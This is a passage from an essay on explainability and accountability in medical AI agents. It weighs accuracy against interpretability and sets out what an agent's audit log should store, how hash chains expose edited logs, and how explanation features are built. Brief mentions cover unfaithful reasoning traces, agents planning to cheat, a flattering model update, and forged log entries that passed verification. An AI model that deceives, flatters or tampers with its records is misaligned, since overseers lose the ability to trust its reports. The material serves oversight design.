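London concludes that validated accuracy should come before explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would confine each system to tasks on which testing has shown it to be reliable, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the system with ordinary care and measure patients' health.

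He also thinks readable models are risky because people mistake correlations for causes. His example is a pneumonia-risk model that ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, describes the same risk for explanations in general.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy and patients' health are different things. A diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it well, and experts often reject advice from software they find opaque, even when following it would give better results. An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two systems. Doctors working alone are right in 70% of cases. An opaque system is right in 90%, but doctors follow it only half the time. An interpretable system is right in 85%, and they follow it nine times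 in ten. If their decision to follow has nothing to do with whether the system is right, the results are:

- opaque system: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%
- interpretable system: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 70% = 83.5%

Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that this always happens. They accept that black boxes could do patients a lot of good, and say that nobody can know in advance whether black boxes or interpretable systems will do more. They add that even if clinicians' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers may have a reason to satisfy it, because a system can't help anyone if it isn't used. This is sensible advice about adoption, but by O'Neill's standard it would leave any misplaced distrust uncorrected.

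The comparison with aspirin has a weakness. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. An old trial of an agent may therefore describe software that the operator has since replaced, whereas an old trial of aspirin is still informative. London's answer would be to keep auditing systems in use, which he already recommends.

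### What refusing an opaque system could cost

London wrote when medical AI mostly classified images and calculated risks. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, an agent that asks for information about a case, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as simulating a panel of clinical experts. People can inspect MAI-DxO's questions and test orders, but it runs on language models, and nobody can fully explain how such a model arrives at each step.

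The hardest part of the benchmark was 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the agent scored 80% and physicians 47%.

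Suppose those rates held for a hundred real patients with very hard conditions, each seeing one generalist. A hospital that refused to use the agent because nobody could interpret it would correctly diagnose 47 fewer of them. Anyone who wants to require interpretability has to say what would make up for that loss.

However, the cases were simulations, and the true loss could be much smaller. The physicians worked individually, whereas a real generalist would refer many of these patients to specialists. The study also did not measure treatment or patients' health, the gap Hatherley and colleagues describe. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the agent's assessments with physicians'.

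Rudin's proposed rule would forbid MAI-DxO only if someone built an interpretable system that performed as well. Her worry about explanations still applies to it, though. The agent was wrong in 17% of hard cases, and a doctor given one of its diagnoses would want to know whether that diagnosis is correct.

### Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam: test the system instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods won't show doctors which diagnoses are wrong. They reason that these methods fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough testing is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They conclude that developers should rigorously validate a system on data like those they built it from (internal validation)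 and on data from elsewhere (external validation). They caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

Hatherley and colleagues, who defend interpretability, also have a low opinion of post-hoc methods. They imagine a program that rates a breast scan as high risk and highlights the features that most influenced the rating. Even if those features look relevant, the highlighting gives a physician who disagrees with the rating little reason to change her mind, because it describes how the program reached the rating but doesn't show whether the rating is good.

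Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explainable AI against its critics. The best reason for wanting explanations as well as tests is that tests measure how often an agent is right across many patients, while a physician has to judge its output for one. Suppose tests show that a renewal agent is right in 99% of cases. Ruth's physician has to judge whether her case belongs to the other 1%, and the overall rate doesn't help because it is the same for every patient. Developers can report separate rates for older patients or for those on several drugs, but no group will consist only of patients exactly like Ruth. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* therefore recommends letting physicians reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, so that they can evaluate it.

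Ghassemi and colleagues could accept that goal and still deny that current methods reach it. The paper that recommends it also calls existing approaches somewhat unsatisfactory. The remaining disagreement is largely factual and concerns how often explanations are faithful and whether clinicians who see them catch more errors. If explanations are rarely faithful and don't help clinicians catch more errors, requiring them would add burden and false reassurance.

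### Durán and Jongsma: belief and action

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing for practical reasons. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a philosophical theory of why it can justify belief. They call it computational reliabilism:

1. A person has good grounds to believe a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, even if she cannot follow the process.
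2. People can gather evidence of an algorithm's reliability without looking inside it.
3. Knowing a result does not settle what to do about it, because that also depends on values and on which risks are acceptable.

A physician can therefore have good grounds to believe an opaque system's output without having sufficient grounds to act on it. One of their examples is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors who both believe the prediction can disagree about the safest response. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

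The evidence of reliability comes from four sources. Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data. They check whether a result is merely an artefact of the model. They look at its past successes and failures, and they ask experts. A good record alone is too little, since an unreliable system may have been lucky. The theory expresses this as a comparison of probabilities:

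P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was lucky before)

The inequality sets no minimum reliability. A system that is right 60% of the time satisfies it when the alternative is right 50% of the time, but neither is reliable enough to calculate chemotherapy doses. Someone still has to decide how reliable a system must be, which depends on what an error would do to the patient.

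Durán and Jongsma have another argument against relying on transparency. If a second program displays the workings of a black box, the user needs grounds to trust that program, which she can't check either. Rudin sees the same weakness and favors models that need no second program. Her position avoids the problem because the whole model can be a one-page list of rules. Durán and Jongsma object that such simple models may defeat the purpose of using AI. Their objection seems right for the cases MAI-DxO solved but wrong for predicting rearrest in Broward County.

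Véliz and colleagues reply that belief and action are hard to separate in medicine. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the algorithm is opaque, the patient and her doctor cannot find those judgements or challenge them. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system rank several suitable treatments, with their risks, and leave the patient to choose. This helps, though the ranking could contain the same hidden judgements.

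A reliable algorithm can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly treats doubtful scans as serious cancer when patients live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may go on doing so, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Nobody can easily see that an operation was unnecessary, so the error may not show up in the system's record. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it.

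Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, reply that their list of evidence is open to additions, such as measures of the system's uncertainty. They also say that a physician using an opaque system need not be a programmer, but must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and their quality. Ruth's supervising physician would understand the input data only if she knew that the pharmacy database holds no laboratory results.

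### Reasons for objecting

These arguments mostly concern people deciding whether to rely on a system, but people it has already harmed need to be able to object. In *From chat to act*, Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025) define contestable AI as AI built so that people can "question, examine and steer" how it makes decisions.

The case for explanation is strong here because reliability cannot replace it. To object to a decision, a person has to identify a false fact, a missing fact or a bad rule. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's operation and tells her only that its software is right 95% of the time. She learns that people in her position are usually wrong to complain, but she has nothing specific to dispute. Raising the figure to 99% would make her position worse, because her complaint would seem even less likely to be justified.

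*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* calls an explanation of the entire decision process neither feasible nor necessary, and asks instead for answers to narrower questions, such as which factors mattered most, which were decisive or why results diverged. The EU's Court of Justice similarly suggested telling people how different data would have changed a result. Rudin doubts that such answers are enough for high-stakes decisions. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, but the smallest useful change can differ from person to person, and the answer omits anything missing from the lender's database.

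Sometimes a record is enough to support an objection. If Ruth complained that the agent never looked for a kidney test, she could prove it with the list of the agent's queries. But suppose the agent had her test result and renewed her tablets anyway, yet sent a neighbour with the same result to a physician, and every fact in the record is correct. To contest the decision, Ruth would have to find out which factor led the agent to treat them differently, and then argue that it shouldn't have mattered.

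### When the agent acts alone

London's comparison with drugs assumes that a prescriber is watching the patient. A doctor who gives lithium without knowing exactly why it works still orders blood tests, asks about side effects and adjusts the dose. The agent that sends Ruth 90 days of tablets and closes her case does none of this. London's argument can still hold if the operator makes monitoring part of the service, for instance by requiring a recent kidney test and contacting her after a month. Testers would then have to validate the whole service, including the follow-up.

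The reply from Hatherley and colleagues loses much of its force because it depends on clinicians who ignore good advice. When the systems in the invented example act alone, the opaque one is again more accurate, at 90% against 85% for the interpretable one. But the example's clinicians overruled the system at random. A clinician who caught half of the opaque system's errors and left its correct answers alone would raise accuracy from 90% to 95%. Whether removing her helps or harms patients depends on how well she can tell the system's errors from its correct answers, an ability that explanations are supposed to improve.

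Rudin's models take fixed inputs, such as age and number of arrests. A conversational agent decides what to ask next and which database to query, so its inputs depend on its own earlier choices. Dinc and Ardic observe in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that such agents often fail by stopping too early, misusing a tool or not reporting that something is unclear. A readable rule for the final decision would not show that the agent had failed to ask a question it should have asked.

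Her proposal can still apply to part of the agent. A language model could hold the conversation and fill in a short form with Ruth's dose, last refill, side effects and other drugs. A one-page list of rules would then determine whether to renew the prescription or escalate the request. Anyone could check how the form led to the decision, but the step from Ruth's words to the form would be opaque. If Ruth said that she "takes something" for her knee, the model might not record an interacting drug. Developers could measure how often it gets this right by comparing forms with transcripts.

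Durán and Jongsma want people to stay involved in decisions because even a reliable result leaves value judgments for someone to make. When an agent acts on its own output, nobody makes those judgments for the individual patient. The people who set its permissions have to make them beforehand, by choosing which drugs it may renew and when it must escalate. This is easier for a routine renewal than for the baby at risk of sepsis, where doctors with the same facts disagree. Dinc and Ardic would require a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact decisions. Ruth's renewal looks routine from her pharmacy record, and only the blood test the agent never saw shows that it might not be.

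## What an agent's audit record must contain

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) observe in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* that an agent works faster than anyone can watch, so people have to supervise it through its record. Health-record software already logs who opened which chart and when. Roberts and Kowalczyk want these logs to capture sequences of actions, not just single entries, so that an organisation can reconstruct what an agent did.

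Even a complete record shows only what the agent did and wrote, not why the model produced those actions and that text. The same is true of the reasoning trace, because the model wrote that too.

### What to store at each step

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators would need after an agent causes harm. They recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component by default. For a medical agent, with some additions from other proposals, the operator would store:

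1. the exact versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the surrounding software, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words;
2. the inputs as the agent received them, including the patient's own words;
3. each tool call, with its parameters and its full result or error message;
4. the documents the agent retrieved, in the edition it used;
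5. the reasoning trace;
6. the rule or threshold that applied, with its version;
7. the action, with its exact details and its effect;
8. any human approval, including who gave it and what the screen showed them;
9. the time of each entry, and an identifier that links all the entries in one case.

An audit record must show which tools an agent actually used, not only which ones it could use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents, notes that the two may differ.

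A log can mention every action and still contain too little detail for an audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database call logged without the query or the data it returned. The paper also proves that one missing field can make it impossible to decide whether the agent followed a rule, however many other events the log holds. Suppose the operator requires the agent to refer a patient to a physician if she last collected her tablets more than 120 days ago. If the log omits the collection dates, nobody can later establish whether the agent followed that rule.

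The record should also include failed attempts. For example, an agent might try to order 180 tablets, then order 90 after a safety check blocks the first order. A log of only the final order would make the case look routine.

Designers disagree about whether to record the agent's reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it because it can reveal a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their logging prototype. They argue that traces vary between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging them. For a medical agent, keeping the trace seems better, as long as the record labels it as the model's own text. If Ruth's trace read "last fill 870 days ago", an investigator would know to look for a misreading.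 A trace that looked sensible would be weaker evidence, since it might not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### A sample record for Ruth's renewal

Ruth's renewal on 1 December could produce the record below, in which the times, names and version numbers are invented. When her kidneys fail in the spring, a state inspector uses the record to reconstruct the case.

| Entry | Time | Stored content | Question the inspector can settle |
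|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:12:05 | Case R-4471 opens: model build of 14 October, instructions version 18, renewal rules version 7, temperature 0.2 | Which system handled the case? |
| 2 | 9:12:48 | Identity tool 2.3 compares licence photo with account: match | Did the agent have the right patient? |
| 3 | 9:14:02 | Query to pharmacy database: lisinopril, past 24 months | What did the agent look for? |
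| 4 | 9:14:03 | Full reply: physician's prescription; eight fills of 90 tablets at 20 mg a day; last fill 5 September | What data did it have? |
| 5 | 9:14:10 | Lisinopril label, 2026 edition: passages on side effects and interacting drugs | Which medical reference did it use? |
| 6 | 9:14:30–9:16:55 | Questions and Ruth's answers, word for word: no side effects, no interacting drugs | Did it ask about painkillers, and how did she reply? |
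| 7 | 9:17:10 | Reasoning trace: "Stable dose, no side effects, no interactions. Criteria met." | What did the model write before deciding? |
| 8 | 9:17:11 | Model's decision: renew under rules version 7 (full text stored) | Which rules were in force? |
| 9 | 9:17:11 | No approval for this case; Dr Osei approved rules version 7 on 2 November | Who allowed the agent to act alone? |
| 10 | 9:17:13 | Order: lisinopril 20 mg, 90 tablets; pharmacy's receipt number | What did the agent do? |
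| 11 | 9:17:14 | Text of the message on Ruth's screen | What did the operator tell her? |

Entries 3 and 4 show that the agent searched only for prescriptions and received nothing about Ruth's kidneys. The rules in entry 8 do not mention kidney tests. The inspector can conclude that the service had a gap in its design, and entry 9 identifies the physician who approved the rules.

Entries 7 and 8 don't show whether the model based its decision on the criteria. It wrote that Ruth met them, but the record would look the same if the model renewed almost every request for lisinopril and wrote a similar sentence each time.

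### Health-data standards

HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, publishes a widely used format called FHIR. Two FHIR record types cover part of what an agent's audit record must contain.

An AuditEvent is a log entry for a single event. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* has fields for who took part, what they did, which data they used, where and when, and whether it worked. Entry 3 would fit well because AuditEvent has a field for the query itself. AuditEvent also covers "why", meaning an authorised purpose such as treatment rather than a model's reasons. HL7 expects every system involved in an event to file its own entry, so duplicates are normal, and a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a problem. Servers would generally reject requests to change or delete entries.

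A Provenance record describes where a piece of health data came from. For Ruth's new prescription, it could name the software that created it, the physician or company on whose behalf the software acted, and the fill history it used. The record can also carry a digital signature. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, part of a draft for the next FHIR release, requires version information wherever the exact version matters, so the record could point to Ruth's fill history as it stood on 1 December. The draft adds a free-text field for why the activity took place. An operator could put the model's stated reason there, but recording it would not ensure that it reflects how the model reached its decision.

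Neither type has a dedicated field for a reasoning trace or model settings. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* extends them with labels for data that AI produced or changed, and a way to record the model, its input and its output. The version HL7 is still revising makes the labels compulsory and adds a way to record the model's confidence.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller format called MedLog. Each call to a model gets a record with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts such as reasoning traces, outputs, outcomes and feedback. A shared identifier links an agent's steps. The software opens the record when the call starts, so even a failed call leaves an entry, and staff can add outcomes later. An operator could therefore link Ruth's kidney failure to the December renewal.

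MedLog has already exposed a fault in a model that predicts organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Noori and colleagues found that, for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model's predicted risk was 0.18 when their last blood test was under 2 hours old but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to associate recent testing with higher risk, because clinicians order tests when they are worried, so it rated patients with old data as safer. No single record could have revealed this pattern, and the explanation for it is only an inference from comparing many cases.

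General standards for AI logs are less settled. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an international standard had reached its final draft by September 2026 and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum audit fields for agents. They include the action an agent requested but not details such as a message's recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent had sent a prescription, but not the drug or the dose.

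### How a hash chain reveals later changes

An operator facing a lawsuit has a motive to edit its records, and a hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a prototype that controls what agents may do, each entry's hash covers its content, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry affects every hash after it.

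Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code. A toy version that shows the principle multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose another patient reported taking ibuprofen, the agent renewed her tablets anyway, and the operator later changed the recorded number of interacting drugs from 1 to 0.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Recalculated hash |
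|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily dose in mg | 20 | 0 × 3 + 20 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Interacting drugs reported | 1 | 20 × 3 + 1 = 61 | 0 | 60 |
| Tablets sent | 90 | 61 × 3 + 90 = 273, so 73 | 90 | 60 × 3 + 90 = 270, so 70 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 60 and 70 where the record has 61 and 73. The operator could replace those two hashes as well, and the forged chain would then be consistent. To detect this, the auditor needs the original final hash, 73, from someone the operator does not control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that whenever the operator alone runs a log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. With *aiAuthZ*, operators can store the latest hash externally, where it cannot be changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain.

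In another test, on a simulated log of 10,000 events, a plain chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches made those changes detectable too.

This protection adds little time, storage or expense. The full prototype added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30. In tests in *AuditWeave* (2026), chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to an unprotected list, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs. At 512 bytes per event, Ruth's 11 entries would take less than 6 kilobytes, although long documents and prompts would add to this.

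### False and missing entries

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log. In 14 runs they made the software leave out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others they made it insert a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

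Software can also leave gaps in an audit record by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made, though the records looked normal.

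Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records in one place and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals as altered. The AI model that caught the most alterations flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

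It worked far better to compare the record with a second one, an independent log that Dai and colleagues kept of the messages between the agent's software and the model. On one set of runs, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also found that none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

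For renewals, the pharmacies could supply the second record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that the providers of an agent's tools keep their own logs. If pharmacies received 1,003 orders and the agent's log contains 1,000, three are missing from the agent's log. Pharmacy logs still would not show whether Ruth had told the truth about her painkillers.

Approvals also need independent evidence. Zhao distinguishes a click logged by the agent's own interface from an authorisation that a separate server issues for a specific action. For a prescription renewal, the authorisation should name the drug, dose and quantity, so that nobody can use a physician's approval of 30 tablets to justify 90. The authorisation would still not show what the physician understood.

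Suppose an operator claims that a physician approves every renewal. By Zhao's reasoning, a single renewal with no matching authorisation disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor would have to show that the list of renewals is complete and match each renewal to an authorisation.

### Running the case again

An investigator might try to learn more by replaying the case with the same inputs, but the result may differ because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Noori and colleagues compared the repeated answers of a model at UC San Diego Health that answered questions about patients' notes for a report on sepsis care. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, and they were all the same for 83.6% of the combinations of patient and question. The model was less consistent when it had to interpret a note. When the question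 was whether a note meant that the patient had already been discharged, its answers varied for 36.6% of the patients.

The model may also have changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which made it overly flattering, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Someone replaying a March decision in May could have been testing a model that behaved differently. Databases change too, and Ruth's fill history will have changed by spring.

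Operators can prepare for a replay when they build the agent by pinning the model, instructions and tools to exact versions and keeping those versions available. If they store every tool's reply, an investigator can feed the agent the original fill history instead of querying the live database. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. When an exact replay is impossible, the stored intermediate outputs still show what happened in the original run.

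Replaying a request shows how much the decision varies, but finding rare results takes many replays. Suppose the agent would escalate Ruth's request in 5% of replays. The chance that 20 replays would all end in a renewal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An investigator would need 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%. If every replay ended in a renewal, that would show only that the agent handles the request consistently. To find out why, the investigator would have to change Ruth's answers and see whether the decision changes.

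### What commercial platforms withhold

A hospital that buys an agent may be unable to collect everything on the list. Moore (2026) points out in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* that customers typically cannot fully inspect or control the instructions, the routing of requests between models, the messages between agents, or updates. Anthropic says its research platform Claude Science keeps an auditable history of its outputs, but Moore notes that customers still depend on the company for much of the underlying design. Moore accepts that vendors have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security.

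Contracts can also limit an investigation. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which the companies would normally store nothing. Such an agreement protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the vendor with no copy to compare with the hospital's log.

The hospital can still record what it sends to the model and what the model returns. Noori and colleagues describe software that intercepts and logs each call without modifying the model. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, used MedLog to monitor a commercial model that predicts which patients will miss appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. This comparison needed only the predictions and the attendance records.

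Where reproducibility matters most, Moore recommends open-source agent software and models that the hospital runs itself. The hospital could then freeze every component and rerun Ruth's case in the spring. Moore cautions that access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not make the model interpretable.

### Privacy and volume

The entries that help an investigator most are often the most sensitive, such as Ruth's answers, her drug history and the photo of her licence. MedLog can store references to clinical data instead of the data itself, which reduces the number of copies. This works for an investigation only if the hospital keeps the version the agent saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

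*aiAuthZ* offers a way to delete sensitive content without breaking the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the hashes and the decisions. An auditor can still confirm that the agent renewed Ruth's prescription but can no longer read what she told it. If her kidney damage is discovered after that date, the most important evidence may be gone.

The number of records can overwhelm reviewers. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, more than a thousand per patient. Reviewers therefore depend on search, which works better when each fact has its own field. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that applied to it. A text search returned the relevant entry along with 78 others, while a search on structured fields returned only the relevant entry.

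Noori and colleagues suggest saving detailed traces during pilots and after major updates, and otherwise only for a random sample or for risky cases. That could leave too little evidence about Ruth's case, because her request looked routine. When an agent acts alone, the operator should keep a full record of every case and use sampling only to choose which cases staff review.

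## How medical agents are built to show their reasoning

The stored trace for Ruth's renewal reads "Criteria met", which gives a physician very little to check. Developers have tried several ways to make agents show more of how they reach an answer.

Collaco, Prabha and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reviewed these attempts in *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026). Their search of four databases in November 2025 returned 1,102 records. They read 72 papers in full and kept nine. Of the 63 they dropped, 27 described systems that were not really agents, and 17 described systems with no clear explanation feature. The nine systems perform tasks such as reading chest X-rays, screening for mental illness and detecting Alzheimer's disease.

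All nine systems give their explanations as text, usually as steps written while the system works, and most link the text to retrieved guidelines, papers or databases. Only two also show how much particular features contributed to a result, and only two describe how the system behaves across many patients, which is what a regulator would need. The review calls an explanation "intrinsic" if the system produces it as part of its workflow. The term refers to when the text is produced, so an intrinsic explanation can still be unfaithful. Collaco and colleagues warn that these traces may be plausible rationalisations.

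None of the nine papers reported prospective use in patient care, and none clearly described how a clinician would supervise the agent or step in.

### Dividing the work among roles

Many developers split a task among several agents and show what each one wrote. ENTAgents, one of the nine systems, uses a drafter, a reviser, a supervisor and agents that search for evidence to answer questions about ear, nose and throat medicine. In *CogRad* (2026), which reads chest X-rays, one agent scores regions of the image for signs of disease, another concentrates on the suspicious regions, and a third drafts the report. A verifier then checks each sentence of the draft against the image, and the system rewrites any report with too little support.

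A reader can see where a claim entered the report and whether a later agent questioned it. The risk is that the reader mistakes agreement among several agents for several independent opinions. Suppose a drafting agent and a revising agent each miss 10% of drug interactions. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of interactions. If they are the same model with different instructions, they may miss mostly the same interactions, so that nearly 10% get past both, and the physician sees two approvals in either case.

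Systems that divide the work can answer more accurately, though it is hard to tell how much the division itself contributes. *RadAgents* (2025) reports 73.6% accuracy on questions about chest X-rays, against 56.4% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Without its tool for retrieving visual evidence, the system scored 66.9%, so retrieval accounts for 6.7 points of the 17.2-point lead.

A report may be wrong even if people can inspect the trace behind it. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes reports on chest CT scans and keeps every intermediate decision and tool call for the clinician. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms. Averaged over types of finding, the agent beat CT-Chat, a model without the stepwise process, by 5.8 points, a relative gain of 35.4%. These figures imply scores of about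 16 out of 100 for CT-Chat and about 22 for the agent.

### Linking answers to documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input before the model answers. It usually turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (2025) describes the method as a way to make medical reports more accurate by basing them on retrieved passages. Retrieval also lets the agent cite a source for each claim.

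In DSM5AgentFlow, another system in the Mayo Clinic review, a therapist agent interviews a simulated client, and a diagnostician agent links the client's answers to criteria in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. A psychiatrist could check whether the client gave the quoted answer, whether the manual contains the criterion, and whether the answer meets it.

These checks show that evidence supports the diagnosis, but not that the model used that evidence. Collaco and colleagues suggest testing whether the cited evidence contributes to decisions, which requires an experiment, not just careful reading.

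The reader also sees only what the search returned. Suppose the software keeps passages with a similarity of at least 0.75. The passage on painkillers in Ruth's drug label scores 0.81, and a relevant warning about kidney function scores 0.74. The agent would cite a real label accurately, but the physician would have no sign that the search had left out the warning. An operator could reduce this risk by also logging passages that score just below the threshold.

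### Arguing against a proposal

In *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a generator proposes a treatment in a fixed form, stating that, given certain facts about the patient, the treatment promotes a particular goal. A verifier then checks the proposal against a list of critical questions: is there evidence that the treatment promotes the goal, has it caused side effects, can it achieve the goal, and are there alternatives? If an answer is unsatisfactory, the generator has to produce a new argument that attacks the old one.

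When the exchange ends, an ordinary program called a symbolic solver works out which arguments to accept. It accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if another argument attacks its attacker.

One test question concerns an 18-year-old woman with migraines and an essential tremor, a condition that makes the hands shake. She needs a drug to prevent the headaches. The system produced five arguments:

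- A: consider valproic acid.
- B: consider propranolol.
- C: consider verapamil.
- D: there is a risk of serious side effects, including liver damage and birth defects.
- E: valproic acid could make her tremor worse.

D and E attack A and are not attacked themselves, so A is rejected. Arguments for different drugs automatically attack one another, so B and C each counter the other's attack and both remain acceptable. The solver therefore suggests propranolol or verapamil and gives D and E as the reasons for excluding valproic acid.

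This is much more useful to a physician than a list of steps, because she can see why the system rejected a drug and dispute that reason. The solver computes the result from the graph of arguments, so this part of the explanation is faithful by construction. However, nobody can see why the language model produced those five arguments, and the solver can't check whether they are true or whether one is missing.

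The graph also represents medical judgement crudely. Many physicians would prefer propranolol here because it is a common treatment for essential tremor, but the graph records only attacks and cannot represent that preference. The system's rules also forbid an argument for a drug from attacking an argument about side effects, so a side effect that the model invented could eliminate a good drug.

Hong and colleagues compared the method with asking the model directly and with asking it to write a reasoning trace first. They used 300 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 300 from PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. To measure explainability, they gave the records of 100 MedQA cases to another language model and counted how often it could predict the decision. These are the results with GPT-4, an older model:

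| Method | MedQA accuracy | PubMedQA accuracy | Decisions predicted from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8% | 72.9% | 68% |
| Reasoning trace | 71.4% | 77.2% | 73% |
| ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% | 91% |
| Earlier rule-based system | not tested | not tested | 95% |

The gain on MedQA is large. The explainability score is harder to interpret, because a record that ended with the name of the chosen drug would get close to 100% even if every reason before it were invented. Hong and colleagues conclude that the method helps users understand decisions, but no clinician or patient took part in the test.

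Sometimes no proposed treatment survives the agent's own objections. Hong and colleagues conjectured that this happens exactly when the model's reasoning contains an error. They could identify an error in only 63% of such cases in their own data, so the conjecture is too strong as stated. The signal could still be useful for deciding when to escalate, since an agent that cannot defend any option should probably pass the case to a physician, even if that sometimes proves unnecessary.

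### Named findings between image and report

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people can name, such as "fluid around the lung", and then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested such models on grading X-rays and identifying birds, and found their accuracy competitive with that of ordinary models.

Alam, Srivastav and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG*, used such a model to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. GPT-4 listed 20 concepts for each class. One model turned the X-ray into numbers, another did the same for each concept, and the similarity between the two became the concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results. An invented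 example with two concepts and two classes shows the arithmetic:

| Concept | Score | Contribution to "pneumonia" | Contribution to "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
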